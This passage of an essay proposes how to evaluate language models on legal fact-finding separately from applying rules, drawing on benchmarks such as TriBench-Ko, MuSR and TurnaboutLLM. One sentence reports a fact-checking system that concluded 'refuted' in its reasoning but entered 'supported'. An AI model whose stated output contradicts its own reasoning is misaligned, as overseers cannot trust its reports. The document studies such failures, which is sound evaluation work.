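*TriBench-Ko* (2026) uses Korean legal material to test four kinds of work that models might do for judges. In the task called "evidence analysis", the model reads an invented complaint, adapted from a real civil case, and judges whether a statement about the evidence is correct. The statement might describe what a contract or a receipt is supposed to prove. The task does not test whether the model can decide whom to believe.

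In the keys case, the equivalent task would be to recognise that the tenant offers the neighbour's statement as proof of when the keys were returned. This is useful because a judge with a thick file needs to know which document bears on which dispute. But a model could do it perfectly without establishing whether the neighbour was right.

On some items in this task, models had to answer correctly every time the question was repeated or reworded. GPT-5.4 had the highest accuracy of the 13 models, at 84.9%, followed by the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B at 83.6%. The task draws on only 39 source items, so this difference means little.

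The benchmark also treats fact-finding as something a model should avoid. Some of its incorrect statements use phrases such as "the court finds that the facts are established", and a model that accepts them loses marks for "adjudicative overreach". This makes sense for an assistant, since Korean guidelines leave such findings to judges, but it means that a good score is no reason to let the model make them.

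*PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of practical legal work, has separate marks for the facts, conclusion, reasoning and statutes in its case-analysis task. The mark for facts could show whether a model reached the right conclusion from the wrong facts, but it measures fact-finding only when the case material conflicts. If every document gives the same date, a model can earn the mark by copying it.

Tests of current models on complete, unedited case files are hard to find. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) comes closer by using real court filings and only what was on the record at each stage, which avoids relying on facts written after the decision. It estimates the chances that the plaintiff will win, lose or settle, and evaluates these estimates on later cases.

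However, the forecasts also draw on which judge and law firms are involved, and on the results of similar cases. A forecast could be accurate because a particular judge usually sides with landlords, even if it ignored the neighbour's statement. Such a forecast would still help a tenant decide whether to settle, but it would be no basis for deciding when the tenant returned the keys.

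## How to evaluate the two steps separately

To find which step causes a model's errors, an evaluator needs cases with conflicting evidence, a reliable record of what happened, and a way to work out what the rule requires on any set of facts. The evaluator can then rerun the cases, replacing one step at a time with a correct version, and see which errors disappear.

The design below is a proposal that draws partly on published work. Liu and colleagues compared decisions based on evidence, on a model's own findings and on a court's findings. *MuSR* (Sprague, Ye and colleagues, 2023) contains mysteries whose answers a program can compute from hidden facts. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) recommends test versions that change one property at a time. The full 2×2 comparison, the score for copied testimony and the reporting checklist are untested suggestions.

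### Findings before the decision

The model should answer a fixed list of factual questions before it decides anything. For each, it gives a probability, states whether the fact is proved, and cites the passages it relied on. The evaluator writes the questions, so that every model answers the same ones, and keeps them plain. "On what date did the landlord receive the keys?" is a better question than "Did the tenant comply with the lease?" because answering the second requires applying the rule.

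The cited passages matter because a model can reach the right answer for a bad reason. *WORTH Benchmark* (2026) notes that existing tests based on detective stories mostly score the conclusion, such as the culprit's name, and don't require models to identify the supporting sentences. The prompts for two mystery benchmarks in *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026) ask only for the number of the best option.

A model may also state one finding and act on another, like the fact-checking system that concluded "refuted" in its reasoning and then entered "supported". The decision should therefore come from a second session that receives the findings and the rule but not the evidence. The evaluator can then tell whether the findings or the rule led to a wrong decision.

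Splitting the work may change how well a model does, so the evaluator should also give the model each whole case file and ask once for a decision. In one of Sprague and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 solved 80.4% of murder mysteries when it answered in one go. It solved 77.6% when it judged each suspect's means, motive and opportunity separately and a fixed count of those judgments determined the culprit. With one worked example in the prompt, both methods reached 86.0%. Separating the steps made little difference to accuracy in that test, but it lets the evaluator see where an error began.

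### The substitution test

The evaluation can use either the model's own findings or reference facts, which it treats as correct. Either the model or a reference method that always gets the rule right can then apply it. The table shows how many decisions might be wrong under each of the four combinations, for 1,000 invented cases.

| | Model applies the rule | Reference application |
|---|---|---|
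| **Model's findings** | 260 wrong | 160 wrong |
| **Reference facts** | 140 wrong | 0 wrong |

If the evaluator corrects the facts first, the errors fall from 260 to 140, so the evaluator would attribute 120 errors to fact-finding and the remaining 140 to applying the rule. If the evaluator corrects the application first, the errors fall from 260 to 160, so the evaluator would attribute 100 to applying the rule and 160 to fact-finding. The order of correction changes which step appears to cause more errors, even though the model and the cases are the same.

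This happens because some of the wrong decisions contain two mistakes. The next table breaks down the 260.

| Cases | What went wrong | Correcting only the facts | Correcting only the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A false finding | Fixes the decision | Leaves it wrong |
| 80 | A misapplied rule | Leaves it wrong | Fixes the decision |
| 60 | Both, and either was enough | Leaves it wrong | Leaves it wrong |
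| 20 | Both, and neither was enough alone | Fixes the decision | Fixes the decision |

Suppose the tenant returned the keys on 30 May, but the model finds that they came back on 2 June and also misreads the deadline as 15 May. Either mistake alone would make the tenant pay, so the 60 cases like this are attributed to whichever step the evaluator corrects last. Now suppose the model finds that the keys came back on 31 May and reads "by 31 May" as "before 31 May". Each mistake would be harmless alone, but together they cost the tenant a month's rent. The 20 cases like this are attributed to whichever step the evaluator corrects first.

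One common solution is to average the results from the two orders, which game theorists call the Shapley value. Here it assigns 140 errors to fact-finding and 120 to applying the rule. But an organisation deciding what to improve needs the breakdown more than the average. Perfect fact-finding alone would prevent 120 errors, perfect application of the rule alone would prevent 100, and preventing the other 60 would require both.

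Statisticians would usually summarise the overlap as an interaction, which here is 260 − 140 − 160 + 0 = −40. This figure subtracts the 60 cases from the 20, so it understates how often the two mistakes occur together. If there were 40 cases of each kind, the interaction would be zero even though 80 decisions contained both mistakes.

The evaluator should also check the correct decisions, because two mistakes can cancel out, and correcting only one would make the decision wrong. The invented figures leave out such cases. Each combination also needs several runs, because a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, and a single run may put a case in the wrong group.

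Liu and colleagues' experiment covers only the left-hand column of the 2×2, because a model always applied the law. Liu and colleagues also removed the evidence list when they supplied the court's facts, so two things changed at once. In the design proposed here, the session that applies the rule never receives the evidence, and only the findings differ between the rows.

An incomplete file can cause errors that come from neither step. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested this with general-knowledge questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 44.6% correctly with no supporting material, 81.2% with half of it and 94.8% with all of it. With irrelevant material it answered 20.4% correctly, less than with none. If the neighbour's statement is missing from the file, the evaluator may learn little from a wrong date about how well the model weighs evidence. The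 evaluator should therefore run some cases twice, once with a complete file and once with an incomplete one.

### A rule that a program can apply

The top right-hand cell of the 2×2 needs the correct result for the model's findings, even where those findings are false. A past judgment can't supply this, because it shows only what followed from the facts the court found. A program can apply the rule to any facts. For the keys case it needs two instructions:

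1. If the probability that the keys came back by 31 May is above 0.5, the tenant owes nothing.
2. Otherwise, the tenant owes June's rent.

The second instruction includes the burden of proof, since the tenant loses if the evidence is balanced. When the program makes the decision, a wrong result must come from the findings or a fault in the program. The evaluator can look for faults by running the program on settled cases with dates on either side of the deadline.

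An evaluator can also use a program to identify which findings matter, by changing one finding and running the program again to see whether the outcome changes. A model might get nine facts in ten right and still miss the only one that decides the case, so the evaluator should report accuracy on these decisive findings separately.

Sprague and colleagues' murder mysteries each have two suspects, and the murderer is the one with the means, the motive and the opportunity. The innocent suspect has two of the three, plus a suspicious but irrelevant detail such as belonging to a gang. GPT-4 turned each of these facts into more specific clues, then wrote a story of about 900 words around them. Automatic checks kept words such as "motive" out of the clues, so that readers had to infer the motive.

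In one of the stories, someone poisons Murray with bleach, which both suspects, Gloria and Chris, could get. Gloria wanted revenge because Murray had leaked her choreography to a rival troupe. Kimi, a language model, chose Chris, a coach, after reading a possible blackmail motive into an old report about a player who had accidentally swallowed cleaning fluid. In *ABACUS* (2026), a model rates the evidence for each suspect's means, opportunity and motive, and a program adds up the ratings. Gloria scored 2.37 out of 3 and Chris 1.55. Motive accounted for about 82% of the gap, so a reviewer who disagreed with the result would know to check the motive ratings first.

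But choosing the likelier of two suspects is much easier than proving guilt. The model put the chance that the evidence against Gloria was strong at 77% for means, 46% for opportunity and 86% for motive. If those were independent, the chance that all three were strong would be only about 30%, and a court might well acquit her. Because one of the two suspects is always guilty, these mysteries don't test whether a model will say that neither case is proved.

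Programs work well for rules based on deadlines, income limits and lists of conditions, but not for vague terms such as "reasonable notice". Even a simple program depends on how someone defines its inputs. For example, whoever writes the program that checks whether keys were returned must decide whether pushing them through the letterbox of a closed office counts.

### Where the reference facts come from

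Court findings are the easiest reference facts to collect, but a model can agree with a court and still be wrong. Suppose a court is right about 85% of contested yes-or-no facts, and a model agrees with the court 85% of the time. If every disagreement is a court error that the model avoided, the model is right 100% of the time. If the model repeats all the court's errors and adds its own, it is right 70% of the time. Scored on agreement with the court, a perfect model would get 85%, which is lower than the score of a model that copied all the court's findings, including the errors.

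A court may also have found only that the tenant failed to prove when the keys were returned, which doesn't mean they were returned late. It may have heard witnesses whose answers are missing from the file. The table compares four other sources.

| Source | What it secures | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Staged events | A recording of what happened, and witnesses who saw it | Real stakes and large numbers of cases |
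| Invented cases | Control over the truth and the evidence | The disorder of real evidence |
| Real cases settled by later evidence | Real witnesses, documents and motives | A representative sample |
| Expert panels | A careful view of what the file supports | Certainty about what happened |

To study a dispute over when keys were handed over, researchers could stage and film a handover in front of several people, then interview them a month later. They could offer some participants a bonus for convincing a reader of a false date. Others would misremember the date, so checking each detail against the recording would reveal honest mistakes as well as lies. But losing a small bonus matters much less than losing a home or being refused asylum, and Loconte and colleagues call this trade-off between realism and certainty unresolved.

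**Invented cases.** Detective stories and games provide many invented cases. *TurnaboutLLM* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 306 problems from courtroom scenes in the video games *Ace Attorney* and *Danganronpa*. The model reads a list of statements and a list of evidence, and has to find a statement that conflicts with a piece of evidence, such as a witness describing two blows when the autopsy records one. Without the descriptions of the evidence, the models that were retested averaged only about 15%, which suggests that they had not memorised the answers.

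*Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) adapts a detective board game in which players visit locations one at a time and write answers to questions about the case. The True Detective benchmark uses short mysteries from a puzzle website. The table gives the best scores reported for each test, with the year of the experiment.

| Test | Task | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR murder mysteries | Choose between two suspects | 86.0% (GPT-4, 2023) | 94.1% (majority of three) |
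| True Detective | Choose the solution to a mystery | 73.3% (2026) | About 40% to 60% |
| TurnaboutLLM | Match a statement to conflicting evidence | 45.7% (DeepSeek-R1, 2025) | Not measured |
| Watson & Holmes | Write answers, marked from 0 to 3 | 2.46 (o3-pro, 2025) | 1.83 (average) |

Only the True Detective score is from 2026, and Salimi and colleagues measured it on a sample of 50 mysteries. The scores for the other three come from models that newer ones have overtaken, so they probably understate what current models can do. The human figure for True Detective comes from the website's own statistics, which don't show who the players were.

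Published mysteries can also test a model's memory. Leelawat and Griffin report that GPT-4o named the culprit in 84% of the published stories in another benchmark, and did only slightly worse when researchers changed the names. They chose their own game partly because its publisher doesn't put the cases online. MuSR avoids the problem by letting researchers generate new stories whenever they need them.

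Multiple-choice questions make fact-finding look easier than it is. On a set of short everyday stories, the models Salimi and colleagues tested averaged 84.5% when they chose an explanation and 38.2% when they had to write one. Strict marking may account for some of that gap, but an evaluator would still learn more by asking a model when the keys were returned than by asking it to choose between 30 May and 2 June.

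The main weakness of invented cases is that an author plants the clues. A reader of detective fiction can assume that an odd detail matters and that the story contains enough evidence to solve the crime, but neither assumption holds for a tenancy file. Finding a contradiction, as in *TurnaboutLLM*, also doesn't show which of two documents is wrong.

Evaluators can test fact-finding on real cases that later evidence settled. In Deanna Amato's Robodebt case, for example, pay records eventually showed what she had earned, so an evaluator could give a model the file as it stood before those records arrived. DNA tests and rediscovered recordings can settle criminal cases in the same way. The evaluator must remove every document that reveals the answer and check that the model doesn't recognise the case from news reports.

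Cases in which new evidence emerges after a decision are also unusual, because people look for it mainly when they think the decision was wrong. A model that always disagreed with the original official would score well on a test set made up only of overturned decisions, so the set should also include cases in which the later evidence confirmed the first decision.

**Expert panels.** Several experts can read the same file independently and record what it proves. Their time costs money. Niwa and colleagues paid annotators about $7.50 per claim, and a disputed tenancy would take much longer to check. The result also depends on how the experts' opinions are combined. In Niwa and colleagues' benchmark, a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" overrides "not enough information", even if only one of three annotators gave it. That makes sense when one annotator may have found a web page the others missed.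 On a panel that reads one fixed file, the same rule would remove many of the cases needed to test whether a model can call a fact unproven.

A recording shows what happened, while a panel judges what the file supports. If the evidence justifies a probability of 0.77, even a perfect fact-finder will be wrong in 23% of such cases. Researchers can know both what happened and what the evidence supports if they invent the cases and set the probabilities themselves, as Shao and colleagues did with their six reports.

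### Scoring the findings

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the truth, which counts as 1 for a true fact and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better. A finding of 0.77 that the keys came back on time scores about 0.05 if they did and 0.59 if they did not. A model that always answered 0.5 would score 0.25.

To check calibration, the evaluator groups findings with similar probabilities and counts how many in each group were true. A program that gives every tenant a 0.8 probability of timely return, matching the usual rate, would pass this check with a Brier score of 0.16. Suppose a second program, also perfectly calibrated, uses the evidence to give three quarters of the tenants 0.95 and the rest 0.35. Its Brier score would be better, at about 0.09. Reporting both measures shows whether a program's probabilities reflect anything about the individual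 case.

**Stability.** The evaluator reverses the order of the documents, or changes a name or nationality irrelevant to the dispute, and records how far the probability moves and how often the finding changes. The evaluator also reruns the unchanged file as a baseline. If 3% of findings change on a rerun and 11% change when the landlord's papers come first, the order probably accounts for about 8 percentage points. Stability means little without the Brier score, because a model that always answered 0.5 would be perfectly stable.

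**Revision.** A model that reads documents one at a time should change its finding when a later document gives it good reason to. Salimi and colleagues gave eight models evidence about cyberattacks in four to six instalments and asked after each one who was responsible. In 78.5% of 400 runs, the model named the same attacker every time. The first answer was often wrong, since even the best model's final answer was right only 44% of the time. Only seven runs went from a wrong first answer to a right final one. The models ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning, so they may do better in normal use.

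A test for copied testimony uses two versions of a file. In one, the neighbour saw the handover, and in the other, the neighbour only repeats what the tenant said. Suppose a model puts the probability of timely return at 0.45 without the neighbour's statement, 0.77 when the neighbour saw the handover and 0.60 when the neighbour repeats the tenant. In log-odds, the independent statement raises the estimate by 1.41 and the copy raises it by 0.61, so the model gives the copy 43% of the weight of an independent statement when it should give it none. A third version, in which the neighbour saw the handover but also discussed it with the tenant, would show whether a model ignores any witness who has talked to a party.

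**Refusing to find a fact.** Some files should contain too little evidence to prove the date. The evaluator counts how often the model finds a date anyway and how often it calls a provable date unproven. The evaluator needs both figures because the models Xu tested often gave one-sided verdicts on conflicting evidence, and instructions that reduce this tendency can make a model refuse too often.

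If another language model grades the findings, it must see the file. Kumar and colleagues had three models check claims with and without the source. Their balanced accuracy was 0.57 to 0.59 without the source and 0.78 to 0.80 with it, where guessing scores 0.5.

### Changing the evidence or the rule

If most of the risk lies in fact-finding, errors should rise as the evidence becomes more contradictory, even if the rule stays the same. The rival explanation is that vague rules cause most of the errors. An evaluator can test both explanations with different versions of the same case.

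| Version | Evidence, with the deadline fixed at 31 May | Rule, with return on 2 June agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Every document gives the same date | Return the keys by 31 May |
| Harder | The landlord and tenant give different dates | Return the keys promptly after 31 May |
| Hardest | A neighbour supports the tenant and a receipt supports the landlord | Return the keys within a reasonable time after 31 May |

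Combining every level of evidence with every rule gives nine versions. Comparing them would also show whether a vague rule makes conflicting evidence harder to handle. The files should be the same length, with irrelevant text added where necessary, because models can lose accuracy on longer files. The added text has a small effect too. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, models looking for errors lost 2 to 5 points of recall when the right source was hidden among ten irrelevant documents.

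A step from "easy" to "harder" in one column may be bigger than the same step in the other. To check, the evaluator can give every version to several experts and measure how often they disagree. If a set of conflicting documents and a vague rule each divide the experts 20% of the time, the evaluator can compare the model's results on those two versions more fairly. For the vague rules, the only answer key may be what most of the experts decided, so the score would measure agreement with them.

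### Comparing the model with people

People should receive the same files, answer the same questions and state their own probabilities. The program can then apply the rule to their findings to show how many of their errors are factual too. The most useful comparison is with the officials who do the job now, given their usual amount of time.

Leelawat and Griffin compared models with five computer science students on 11 cases. The students earned an hourly wage, so they had no reason to rush, and the best player on each case earned double. GPT-5 scored at about the 98th percentile of human players, but with so few players and only 37 questions, the 95% confidence interval ran from the 86th percentile to the 100th. Students who took longer tended to score higher, so the model might have an even larger advantage over hurried officials. The models' advantage shrank on longer cases, however, and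 the longest was only about 4,000 words, far shorter than many real files.

The number of test cases also matters. If a model is right about 80% of the time, a test with 100 cases has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and a test with 400 cases has a margin of about 4. A test with 50 cases could not reliably show that a model was slightly better than the people it might replace.

### Whether the steps can be separated at all

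A critic could object that real decisions don't divide as cleanly as the design assumes. *TriBench-Ko* notes that the importance of a fact depends on the legal framework. An evaluator who writes the list of factual questions has therefore already used the rule to decide which facts matter, which is part of the model's task.

To measure how much this helps, the evaluator can add a run in which the model writes its own list of questions, then count the decisive facts the list leaves out. If the lease ends liability when the tenant moves out, a model that writes questions only about the keys has misunderstood the rule, even though the mistake first appears as a missing finding.

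The rule can also influence what a decision-maker believes, as with the judge who told Frank that he had decided the facts to avoid an unjust law. To test for this, the evaluator keeps the evidence the same and changes only the consequences of the finding. Suppose that when a month's rent is at stake, a model gives a 0.77 probability that the keys were returned on time, and when the tenant would lose their home, it gives 0.90. The stakes are not evidence of when the keys were returned, though higher stakes might justify a different standard of proof. The difference of 0.13 measures how far the consequences affected the finding.

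These tests answer much of the objection because they let an evaluator report how the two steps interact. They don't help when a finding already contains a judgment, such as that someone spoke "aggressively". Assigning an error to one step is then partly arbitrary, so it is better to report such cases separately.

### What to report

A published evaluation should include:

1. The number of cases, how many had contested facts, and where the cases came from.
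2. The source of the reference facts, and how often experts disagreed about them.
3. The model version, the prompts, the number of runs, and whether the model could ask for more evidence.
4. The errors in all four combinations of the substitution test, and how many decisions contained both kinds of mistake.
5. The Brier score and calibration of the findings, with separate figures for the decisive ones.
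6. The effect of document order and irrelevant identities, next to the effect of a plain rerun.
7. The weight the model gave to copied testimony.
8. How often the model found facts that the file could not prove, and how often it refused to find facts that the file did prove.
9. The results of people who worked from the same files, and how long they took.
10. Which side lost because of the errors.
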